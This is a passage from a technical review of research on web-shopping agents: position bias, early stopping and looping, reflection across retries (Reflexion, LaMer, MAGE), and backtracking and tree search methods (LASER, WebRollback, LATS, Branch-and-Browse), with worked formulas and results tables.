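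We have better evidence on which products agents favour within a page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They asked each model for a good product of a given type, with no further requirements. For each of eight product types, they made 500 arrangements, placing the products at random and varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Because of the random placement, products in the top row were no better on average than those in the bottom row.

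The researchers then fitted a model in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to $e^{U}$, where $U$ adds up the effects of its position, price, rating and other features. If $\beta$ is the effect of being in the top row, and all eight products are otherwise identical, the chance that the agent picks from the top row is

$$P(\text{top row}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

With no position bias, $\beta = 0$ and the chance is 50%. The estimates of $\beta$ were 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4 (a chance of about 77%), 1.045 for GPT-4.1 (74%) and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (59%). GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column. With its row and column effects combined, it would choose the top-left product about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an unbiased shopper.

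Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. The bias also persisted when they received the products as a ranked text list without images, so it does not come only from how they process page images. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row.

It's not certain how far this carries over to WebShop. When only one product met the requested budget, brand or colour, the newest models almost never made a mistake, regardless of the product's position. Position mattered when the request left the choice open. WebShop falls between these cases because the request is specific, but the agent can't see a product's options or many of its attributes until it opens the product. It has to guess which one to open, and position could influence that guess.

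Favouring the top of a search page is also partly sensible, because the search engine lists the closest text matches first. Allouah and colleagues removed that reason in their mock shop by shuffling the products. The shop had no second page and no product pages, so they could measure which product the models chose but not how far the models would search.

Tasks that ask for the cheapest of many products, or for a total over a long order history, are a harder test of paging. An agent that reads only the first page can give an answer that looks complete, and nothing on the page shows that it is wrong. College students who tried shopping tasks in the same 2024 tests as the GPT-4V agents also often failed to check every candidate page when asked for the cheapest or best-reviewed product. An agent doesn't get bored, so it should have an advantage here if it keeps track of the pages it has read.

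### Which causes have researchers tested?

There is fairly direct evidence that training can cause early stopping, since Yao and colleagues' WebShop agent stopped opening second products after reinforcement learning. The role of demonstrations is less clear. An agent that learns only from examples in which every click leads toward the goal has never seen how to recover from a bad click, so it might loop or settle for a poor result. *BrowserForge* tests this indirectly. Tang and colleagues trained their model only on episodes that finished properly and that a second model judged successful. When they trained on the unfiltered episodes instead, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 24.0%, so including failures evidently did not teach the model to recover from them. They did not test examples chosen because they contain a mistake and a recovery. They also don't report how often the model looped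 before training, so their data can't show whether training increased or reduced looping.

Another proposed cause is that agents keep no usable record of what they have seen. This would explain the dead clicks in *BrowserForge* especially well, because the prompt for each step centers on the current screenshot. If a click changes nothing, the next screenshot is the same as the last, and an agent without a record of the click has no basis for choosing a different action. Tang and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to a missing feedback signal rather than a missing skill.

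The loop warnings in *HarnessX* come closer to testing whether agents loop because they don't notice the repetition. The warnings told the agent when it was repeating itself, but they helped only modestly. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted which tasks each change to the harness would fix. The agent went on to solve 20% to 25% of the tasks predicted for the warnings, compared with 37% to 50% of those predicted for changes to the prompt. If agents looped only because they failed to notice the repetition, the warnings should have done better. But the two kinds of change were aimed at different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean. A warning also tells the agent to stop what it is doing without telling it which pages or queries it hasn't tried.

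A growing context could produce the same behaviour even when the record is complete. Because the text of every page stays in the context, the agent has to find the relevant part among thousands of words about products it has rejected. One of the GPT-4V agents put the correct item in its cart and began to check out, then stopped because it no longer judged the item a match for the request. In *HarnessX*, settings that helped the two weaker models keep track of long sessions were among the more productive changes. Neither case isolates the effect of context length. Doing so would require keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant pages to the history, or comparing a full history with a short list of the queries tried and the products rejected.

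Researchers have made something close to the second comparison on a much simpler task, the bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has to try them all enough times to learn which is best, then mostly stick with it. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the rules and all past results in the prompt.

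The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with instructions to reason step by step and a summary, computed outside the model, of the number of tries and average payout for each option. Step-by-step reasoning was not enough when the model was given the raw list of past results instead. In the most common failure, the model had a few unlucky results with the best option and never tried it again. In some other set-ups, it kept choosing all the options about equally often instead of settling on one.

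These two failures look much like early stopping and looping, but they occurred in a task with no web pages to misread or buttons to miss. The benefit of the summary also suggests that a model can have information in its context without being able to use it. The comparison is limited because a bandit's rewards are random, unlike WebShop's search results. The models in the bandit experiments are also several years old, and newer ones may need less help with a bandit problem. On WebShop, however, the agents in *HarnessX* still looped when running on models from 2026.

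The remaining explanation is that agents have no estimate of how useful another page or query would be. This fits the *AgenticShop* agents that noticed a product was over budget and stopped anyway, and the *DeepShop* agent that kept scrolling a page it had already ruled out. But the prompts in these studies did not ask for such estimates, so we don't know whether the agents made poor estimates or ignored good ones. An experimenter could find out by asking the agent before each action how likely the next page is to contain a better product, then comparing its answers with what is on the page.

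## Does reflecting on a failed attempt improve the next one?

An agent that stopped early or went round in circles may do better if it starts again knowing what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this without training the model. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short lesson. The lesson goes into the prompt for the next attempt at the same task, from the same starting state.

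### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three parts. An actor, usually a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, a reflection model receives the trajectory and the verdict and writes the lesson. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the experimenter stops it. The prompt keeps only the last one to three lessons, to stay within the model's context limit. With three lessons $m$ from earlier attempts, the actor in attempt $k$ chooses its actions from

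$$\pi(a_t \mid m_{k-3}, m_{k-2}, m_{k-1}, c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context of the current episode, as before. The model itself stays the same, so anything it learns has to fit into the text of the lessons.

In one of the paper's examples, from the household simulator ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, it opens one drawer after another, finds a mug on desk 1 beside a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. Afterward, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. In the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

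The first half of that lesson is wrong because the order made no difference, and the agent picked up the mug first again in its second attempt. The useful part was the lamp's location, which the agent had learned by exploring in the first attempt and would otherwise have had to find again.

An agent built on GPT-3 that wrote lessons from its failed attempts solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of a ReAct agent that also restarted after failures but wrote no lessons. The ReAct agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds. In one version of the lesson-writing agent, the evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a new attempt when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

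Reflexion also raised accuracy by about 20 points on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Agents that retried without reflecting never solved a question they had failed the first time.

### No improvement on WebShop

Shinn and colleagues ran the same kind of agent on 100 WebShop requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving. It did not significantly outperform plain ReAct, and the lessons it drew from failed attempts were not helpful. On ALFWorld, the largest improvement came between the first and second attempts, so four trials should have been enough to show a similar effect on WebShop, but they could have missed a slower one.

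*Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. In ALFWorld, the agent can see which actions are available, so it can work through them. In WebShop, it has to come up with a search query. HotPotQA also requires queries, but the paper argues that less precise ones work there because Wikipedia's articles are more varied, whereas shop search engines often handle ambiguous wording badly.

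This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and it can't be complete. In the choice-oracle experiment, searching with the instruction text alone brought up a fully matching product in 85.4% of tasks, so the agent doesn't need an inventive query for most requests.

The two environments also differ in what an agent can learn from a failure. Facts it finds during a failed ALFWorld attempt, such as where the lamp is, are still true in the next one. A failed purchase in WebShop shows that one product, with one set of options, was wrong. If the agent knows only that it failed, it can't tell whether the problem was the colour, the size or an attribute buried in the description. It may then write a reflection such as "choose a product that matches the request better", which rules out very little.

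### Later comparisons disagree

In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) used Reflexion as a baseline for their tree-search method, LATS. GPT-3.5 had 30 attempts at each of 50 WebShop instructions. Counting only the best attempt at each, it succeeded on 32.0% without reflection and 35.0% with it, a difference of one or two tasks. The average task score rose from 59.1 to 64.2. Zhou and colleagues describe the two methods as similar and the lessons from reflection as often generic. On HotPotQA, reflection raised accuracy from 38% to 51% with the same model and 50 attempts.

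Without reflection, a single ReAct attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time, and 29 more attempts added only four points. If every attempt had an independent 28% chance of success, nearly every task would have been solved at least once. The agent evidently kept making the same mistakes, and writing reflections on them did little to change that.

Studies using smaller models disagree on whether Reflexion outperforms ReAct. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Reflexion did slightly worse than ReAct on WebShop. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no difference, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) found Reflexion well ahead.

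| Source | Model | ReAct success | Reflexion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, within three attempts | Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, final episode | Qwen3-4B, thinking mode on | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.3% | 21.9% |
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 28.8% |

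The Qwen3 agents almost never succeeded, which makes any effect of reflection hard to see. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Reflexion was already behind on the first attempt, 2.7% against 3.1%, before it had written any lessons, so reflection can't explain that part of the gap.

The Qwen2.5 figures come from a different set-up, with a limit of 15 steps and a prompt containing only the two most recent observations and actions, and they aren't broken down by attempt. If the Reflexion figure counts success over several attempts and the ReAct figure counts one, some of the difference comes from retrying. Other papers have repeated these figures, including *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which quotes them without running the agents again and so doesn't independently confirm them. Dupty, Guo and colleagues also write that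 Reflexion depends on a model's ability to evaluate itself, which is weaker in small models. That seems reasonable, although the smaller of the two Qwen2.5 models gained slightly more in the paper they quote from.

Even for a strong model, the benefit of reflection can vary greatly between tasks. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 up to four attempts per task. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, it succeeded on 70.1% of tasks with plain retries and 98.2% with Reflexion. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes problems in real software projects, the figures were 64.0% and 64.2%. Neither benchmark tests web tasks.

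### LaMer: training across three attempts

None of these agents had been trained to use the lessons it drew from failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, adds that training through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task rather than only to do well on the first try.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each rollout is independent. LaMer runs up to three episodes of the same task in a row, stopping at the first success. If an episode fails, the agent writes a reflection and starts again from the same page, with the earlier trajectory and reflection in its context. Training adjusts the reflections as well as the actions, based on the reward in the following episode.

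For this to encourage exploration, an early episode has to earn credit for a later success. Take a sequence of up to $N$ episodes, count both episodes and steps from 0, and write $r_t^{(n)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of episode $n$. Within a single episode, the return from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there to the end:

$$g_t^{(n)} = r_t^{(n)} + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, r_{t+1}^{(n)} + \gamma_{\text{step}}^2\, r_{t+2}^{(n)} + \dots$$

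The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ makes a reward worth less to an action the longer it takes to arrive. LaMer adds the returns of the later episodes:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

A second discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, determines how much credit earlier attempts receive for a later success. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

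Suppose the agent buys the red sneaker in the first episode and fails, then buys the right one in the second. Ignoring the discount within episodes, the first episode has a return of

$$G^{(0)} = 0 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

If the agent succeeds only on the third attempt, the first episode gets $0.6^2 \times 10 = 3.6$. It would get 10 if the first attempt succeeded and zero if all three failed. In ordinary training, a failed first episode gets zero whatever happens afterwards.

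A larger $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ makes it more worthwhile to spend an early episode gathering information, but larger values didn't always work better. On WebShop, 0.6 was among the best settings tested, while the game MineSweeper benefited from 0.9.

### LaMer's results on WebShop

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several ordinary training methods. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduced the strongest of these, GiGPO, which refines GRPO by also comparing different actions taken on the same page. LaMer uses GiGPO for its updates, so the main difference between the two is that LaMer trains across episodes. Both used Qwen3-4B and the same number of rollouts per update. For each task, LaMer ran eight sequences of three episodes, and GiGPO ran 24 independent episodes.

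| Training method | Success within one attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On WebShop, LaMer is 13.9 points ahead of GiGPO after three attempts. The paper's abstract lists gains of 19 points on WebShop and 14 on MineSweeper, but the results table shows the two figures swapped.

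The difference is even clearer among the tasks each agent failed at first. LaMer failed 32.2% of tasks on the first attempt and solved just over half of those on the second. GiGPO failed 26.6% and then solved fewer than one in twenty of them.

On the first attempt, though, LaMer is 5.6 points worse. This is the trade-off its training objective rewards. If we count a success on the second attempt as 0.6 and a success on the third as 0.36, GiGPO's results are worth

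$$0.734 + 0.6 \times 0.012 + 0.36 \times 0.006 \approx 0.743$$

and LaMer's are worth

$$0.678 + 0.6 \times 0.166 + 0.36 \times 0.047 \approx 0.795$$

LaMer therefore leads by about 5 points, not 14, on the measure it was trained on. A user who can make only one purchase would do better with GiGPO.

LaMer also took about twice as long to train. An ordinary method can run all 24 episodes at once, but LaMer can't begin a second episode until the first has finished and the agent has reflected on it.

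### How much does the reflection itself contribute?

By default, LaMer keeps both the earlier trajectories and the reflections in memory. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions that kept only the trajectories or only the reflections.

| Memory kept between episodes | WebShop | MineSweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 89.3% | 69.5% | 34.8% |
| Reflections only | 92.8% | 80.5% | 56.4% |
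| Both | 89.1% | 74.4% | 55.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the reflections were essential. On WebShop, adding reflections to the trajectories made no difference, but replacing the trajectories with reflections gained 3.5 points. The paper suggests that reflections alone work best because they give the agent shorter and more focused guidance. The WebShop gain could be chance, since success rates there varied by about 3 to 4.5 points between training runs in the GiGPO paper's experiments with other models.

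However, giving an agent a memory of earlier attempts isn't enough to improve the next one. When Jiang and colleagues gave the trained GiGPO agent the same trajectories and reflections between attempts, its success within three attempts fell slightly, from 75.2% to 74.0%. This agent was already fairly good at the task, so reflection doesn't fail on WebShop only for models that can barely do it. Agents improve when training rewards them for using their record of earlier attempts, and a raw record works nearly as well as a written reflection.

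*Retroformer* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train only the model that writes the reflections and left the acting model unchanged. It reports 54% success on HotPotQA within four attempts, compared with 50% in earlier work where a much larger model wrote the reflections without this training. LaMer trains one model to both reflect and act, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from better reflections and how much from following them better.

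### Did LaMer learn to explore?

Jiang and colleagues argue that LaMer explores more because its trajectories are more diverse. To measure this, they ran an agent several times on the same task and grouped the trajectories that had exactly the same states and actions. If $p_i$ is the share of trajectories in group $i$, the diversity is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of four trajectories ranges from 0 if they are identical to $\log 4$, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms, if they all differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents' trajectories much more alike, while LaMer preserved more of the original variety.

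This is evidence that LaMer avoids repeating one fixed routine, but weak evidence that it explores better. The untrained model had the highest entropy and succeeded on only 1.4% of WebShop tasks at the first attempt. The measure also counts two trajectories as different if they select colour and size in a different order, even though both visit the same product. It does not show whether the agent tried new queries or opened more items.

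LaMer could recover from many failures without exploring more. Half of the failed WebShop episodes described earlier ended with the right kind of product in the wrong size, colour or quantity. An agent told that its purchase was wrong can return to the same product and select a different option. Counting the new queries and products in second attempts would show how often LaMer does this.

LaMer's results in other environments are stronger evidence that it learned something general. On two types of household task that were absent from its ALFWorld training, it succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained in the ordinary way.

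A later test by another group did not reproduce LaMer's advantage on WebShop. Yang and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B, but with thinking mode on and a 12-turn limit. LaMer reached 70.3% in the final episode and GiGPO reached 79.7%. When they trained their own agent with a LaMer-style return, it improved by only about 0.8 points across episodes.

Their rewards may explain part of this. They scored a failed task as −10 instead of 0. If they applied the same rewards to LaMer, a wrong first purchase followed by a right one would have had a return of

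$$-10 + 0.6 \times 10 = -4$$

where the original reward gives 6. Training would then discourage the kind of first attempt that LaMer is supposed to make worthwhile. They did not test this explanation, and the thinking mode or the turn limit could also matter.

Their own method, MAGE, rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. If $R_n$ is the reward in episode $n$, now counting from 1, the sum over three episodes is

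$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

so without discounting, only the last episode counts. On WebShop, MAGE went from 66.4% in the first episode to 100% by the fifth. This supports the idea that agents can learn to use failed attempts, but it also suggests that the result depends heavily on how training assigns the credit. In each paper, the researchers' own method came out on top.

### Retrying needs a success signal and a reset

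LaMer's reflection prompt for WebShop informs the agent that the task was not successfully completed. That verdict comes from WebShop's hidden reward, which no real shop provides. Without it, the agent wouldn't know whether to try again. Even after three attempts, it would have to decide which purchase was right, whereas the 89.1% counts a task as solved if any of them was. (Three attempts also allow up to three times as many actions, so the figure isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.)

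Alternatively, a model can judge the attempt. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) tested this with Reflexion on WebArena, using evaluators that used screenshots of the pages. It also tested a version that relied on the benchmark's own evaluation.

The programming experiments in *Reflexion* show that reflection can lower accuracy when the agent cannot reliably tell whether its attempt succeeded. The agent wrote its own tests to check its code. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and Reflexion's accuracy was 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 achieved without it. On another set, only 1.4% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. In a separate experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflecting without any tests lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, because the agent kept editing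 programs without knowing whether they were already correct.

Retrying also requires a reset. WebShop returns the agent to the start as if the first purchase had never happened. In a real shop, the red sneakers would be on their way, and a second attempt would mean cancelling the order or paying for another pair. On WebArena, if the agent deletes the wrong review, the review stays deleted on the second attempt unless the experimenter restores the site.

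Retrying after reflection suits information lookup better, because reading a page doesn't usually change it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents across episodes, aiming to broaden their early searches and reduce repetition. These agents can start again without a reset, but they still need a way to tell that their first answer was wrong. A shopping agent could similarly treat its cart as a draft and check it against the request before paying.

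## When do backtracking and tree search help?

A second attempt on WebShop requires a reset, which a real shop doesn't offer. An agent can instead correct itself before it buys, by backtracking to an earlier page and trying another option within the same episode. Tree search extends this by keeping several unfinished paths open. Each state the agent reaches is a node in a tree, each action is a branch, and the search uses a formula or a model to choose which node to continue from.

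All of these methods store something about earlier states, choose one of those states, and return the browser to it. The methods that need the least computation only give the agent better instructions about going back, while those that need the most examine dozens of states for a single task.

### Page instructions and a list of rejected products

The example episodes in ReAct prompts usually contain no mistakes. *LASER* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that such forward-only examples leave the agent unable to recover from a wrong click.

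They defined four states for WebShop, including the search, results and item pages, and gave the agent separate instructions and a list of allowed actions for each, but no example episode. The allowed actions on a results page include turning to the next page and going back to search, and the agent goes back by clicking the site's own buttons. It also keeps a list of products it has examined and rejected, and buys one of them if it runs out of steps.

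With GPT-4 on 500 WebShop instructions, LASER succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 34.0% for ReAct with the same model. Removing LASER's list of rejected products lowered its success rate only to 48.4%, but lowered its task score from 75.6 to 71.2. The list mostly helps the agent buy a product that nearly matches the instruction when it would otherwise buy nothing. In the earlier sneaker calculation, the list raises $f$, the reward the agent gets if further searching fails.

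It is unclear how much of the 16-point gain comes from recovering after mistakes. The ReAct agent often tried to click "next page" on product pages, which have no such button, and sometimes turned pages until it ran out of steps. LASER's lists of allowed actions prevent the invalid clicks. LASER's most common episode had only three transitions (search, select, buy), with no backtracking. When Ma and colleagues added an example to each of LASER's prompts, success on 200 instructions fell from 52% to 50%, a difference of four tasks. They did not test an example of recovering from a mistake.

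Some episodes that ran out of steps still ended in a full match. The agent must have opened the right product earlier and then gone back to look for something else, which is a risk when an agent backtracks readily.

### Letting the model decide when to go back

*WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) makes going back a separate decision. After every action, the model evaluates the new page and chooses whether to continue or roll back. If it rolls back, a second prompt lists all the earlier states and the model picks one. The browser then loads the web address saved for that state, so the agent can go back several steps at once.

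This agent was compared with a one-way agent, which had only the usual back button, and a best-first agent, which could switch to whichever state had the highest estimated value. All three worked on live websites and could take up to 16 steps. The table gives the share of tasks completed in full, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model and tasks | One-way | Best-first | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
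| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100 randomly chosen tasks | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

Rollback beat the one-way agent by 2 to 6 points. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, but all of them favor rollback. The one-way agent got stuck and had to restart or click back repeatedly in 19% of episodes, compared with 7% for rollback. With a limit of eight steps, the three methods performed about equally, presumably because the agents had little time to try a second path.

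The best-first agent switched states more often but gained little or nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page on the right path may show no sign yet that it leads to the goal, so the agent estimates its value as low and leaves it for a page that looks more promising. Rollback and one-way episodes took similar numbers of steps, but the step count excludes the model calls used to judge pages and choose where to return.

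HintNavigator (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space*) gives the agent more information for decisions about backtracking. It divides the agent's memory into a "declarative" history of facts from the pages and a "procedural" history of past actions and the reasons for them. At each step, one model call updates the facts, a second turns the action history into a short hint, and a third uses both to choose the next action. In one example, the agent has to count a shop's reviews and wrongly opens "Reports". It then receives a hint to go back and try "Marketing", where it finds the reviews. To return to an earlier page, the agent uses the back button or enters an address.

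HintNavigator completed 36.5% of WebArena's tasks with Qwen2.5 72B, but it made three model calls per step. AgentOccam-J, a strong earlier agent, completed 28.6% with the same model. HintNavigator backtracked in 40.8% of its trajectories, compared with 24.8% for AgentOccam-J.

More backtracking does not seem to explain the higher success rate, though. Mo and colleagues also tested versions of HintNavigator with different memories.

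| What the agent receives | Trajectories with backtracking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and hint | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| Hint only | 37.0% | 30.1% |
| Both histories, without a hint | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Action history only | 23.5% | 26.4% |
| Facts only | 12.8% | 27.6% |

An agent with both histories but no hint backtracked almost as often as the full system, but its success rate was 8 percentage points lower. It also did hardly better than the agent with only the facts, which backtracked a third as often. Backtracking is useful only if the agent then makes a better choice, and the hint probably helped with that choice. The hint made less difference with Llama 3.1 70B, where the full system succeeded on 27.2% of tasks and the version without a hint on 24.4%.

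### Best-first tree search

In LASER, WebRollback and HintNavigator, the agent follows one path until it has a reason to leave it. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, have it try several actions from the same page before committing to any. The search keeps a frontier, here meaning a queue of states waiting for examination, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the state with the highest priority from the queue and return to it.
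2. Estimate its value $v$, between 0 and 1. If this is the highest value so far, remember the state as the best.
3. Stop if $v$ reaches a set threshold or the search has examined $c$ states. The agent then goes to the best state and continues the task from there.
4. Otherwise, unless the path has reached the maximum depth $d$, ask the model for $b$ different actions. Execute each one and add the resulting states to the queue with priority $v$.

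Each new state starts with the value of the page it came from. After the agent tries five links on one page, all five resulting states have the same priority, and the agent learns which is best only by examining them. Koh and colleagues chose this design because evaluating each state immediately would require more backtracking.

To estimate a value, GPT-4o sees the instruction, the screenshots so far, the earlier actions and the current address. It answers that the task is complete (1), that it is incomplete but on track (0.5), or that it has failed (0). The search averages 20 such answers. If 4 of them are "complete", 10 are "on track" and 6 are "failed", then

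$$v = \frac{4 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0}{20} = 0.45$$

The experiments used $b = 5$, $d = 5$ and $c = 20$, and the agent could take at most five actions per episode. Because the search can start again after each action, it may examine up to 100 states in an episode. That is still a small sample, since five options on every page allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five actions. Success therefore depends heavily on the value estimates used to choose which sequences to follow.

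On the full WebArena benchmark, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark of 910 tasks that involve images, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Tasks that take a person four to nine actions benefited most, with success rising from 12.7% to 22.2%.

Better value estimates would have improved the results further. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% when GPT-4o judged each state once, and 37.0% when the search averaged 20 judgements of each state. The agent succeeded 43.5% of the time when the search used the benchmark's hidden reward instead of an estimate. That reward gives no credit for partial progress, so even it couldn't guide the search toward a goal it had not reached.

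### How LATS chooses between two pages

Best-first search does not examine a low-valued state while higher-valued ones remain. LATS, which Zhou and colleagues compared with Reflexion on WebShop, is designed to return to states it has visited less often. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, best known from Go programs.

LATS starts at the first page and moves down the tree, picking one branch at each level until it reaches a state it has not expanded. The language model proposes $n$ actions from that state, and the agent tries them. LATS gives each new state an initial value based on the model's score and how often the model proposed the same action. The agent then continues from the most promising state to the end of the episode, which on WebShop means a purchase. LATS uses the reward to update the average value of every state along the path. If the purchase was wrong, the model also writes a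 reflection for later attempts.

When choosing a branch, LATS picks the state $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the average value of the state, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it and $N(p)$ is the number of visits to the page before it. The second term is a bonus for exploration that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often. The weight $w$ sets how much the bonus counts.

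Suppose an agent looking for the black-and-blue sneakers has tried two queries. Results page A came from the full description, and results page B from "waterproof sneakers". The agent has gone through A eight times with an average value of 0.60, and through B twice with an average of 0.40. With $w = 1$,

$$\mathrm{UCT}(A) = 0.60 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{8}} \approx 1.14$$

$$\mathrm{UCT}(B) = 0.40 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2}} \approx 1.47$$

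LATS chooses B even though A has the higher average reward so far. If the next purchase through B gets a reward of 0.25, B's score is still higher than A's, 1.24 to 1.15. If the following purchase gets 0, B's average drops to 0.26 and its score to 1.05, below A's 1.16, and LATS goes back to A. With $w = 0.2$, it would have chosen A from the start.

In that WebShop comparison, LATS succeeded on 38.0% of the 50 instructions, against 32.0% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts, a difference of only three tasks. LATS also had 30 trajectories per instruction, with five proposed actions at each expansion. Its task score was 75.9, compared with 59.1 for ReAct. This larger difference suggests that LATS mainly found closer matches on instructions it still failed.

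Like Reflexion, LATS depends on WebShop's hidden reward and free resets. Koh and colleagues' agent estimates its own progress, so their main results don't depend on a hidden reward.

### WebPilot and Branch-and-Browse

Searching a long task as a single tree takes a lot of computation, so two later systems split the task into subtasks. WebPilot (2025) uses several cooperating language-model agents and Monte Carlo tree search. It completed 37.2% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and a search budget of 10 for each subtask, according to a comparison in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025).

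*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui et al., 2025) uses best-first search within each subtask and rewrites the subtask if it doesn't fit what the site contains. For every page, the agent stores a summary and a list of the actions it has tried there, so a new branch can avoid repeating a useless click from an old one. While it works on one branch, it evaluates waiting pages in the background and opens plain links in advance.

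Branch-and-Browse completed 35.8% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. It averaged 12.4 minutes per successful task instead of 20.8, though the times aren't exactly comparable because the two systems solved different sets of tasks. The paper leaves failed tasks out of these averages because they often involved repetitive loops, so keeping a tree did not eliminate looping.

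Both best-first papers varied the depth of the search and the number of actions tried on each page.

| Maximum depth | Actions per page | Koh and colleagues, 200 VisualWebArena tasks | He and colleagues, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% | 35.8% |

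In both experiments, trying five actions and looking just one step ahead produced about 60% of the full gain, and looking two steps ahead produced more than 80%. The agent seems to benefit mostly from seeing where several links lead before choosing one. Returning from deep in a wrong path adds less. (The two columns are remarkably similar for different agents on different benchmarks, so a replication by a third group would be useful.)

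Not all of Branch-and-Browse's lead over the earlier search comes from its tree. With its page memory and no branching, it scored 23.9% on WebArena (first row), which was already better than Koh and colleagues' full search.

### Returning to a state that may no longer exist

Unlike a chess program, a web agent often can't take back a move exactly. The browser's back button may lose the scroll position or text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole environment and replay every action on the path to the earlier state. A live website can't be reset this way, so replaying a path that includes posting a comment would post the comment twice.

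Loading a saved address, as WebRollback does, is faster, but an address doesn't always capture a half-completed form or an open menu. Branch-and-Browse loads the nearest saved address and replays only the actions after it. Turning off this feature slowed tasks only slightly, and less than turning off the background evaluation did.

Replay can also go wrong without any error message. If a product has sold out and the list has moved up, clicking the third result opens a different product. WebOperator therefore replays the path in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. On a site that changes constantly, every attempt to backtrack may fail, so the agent can only follow a single path.

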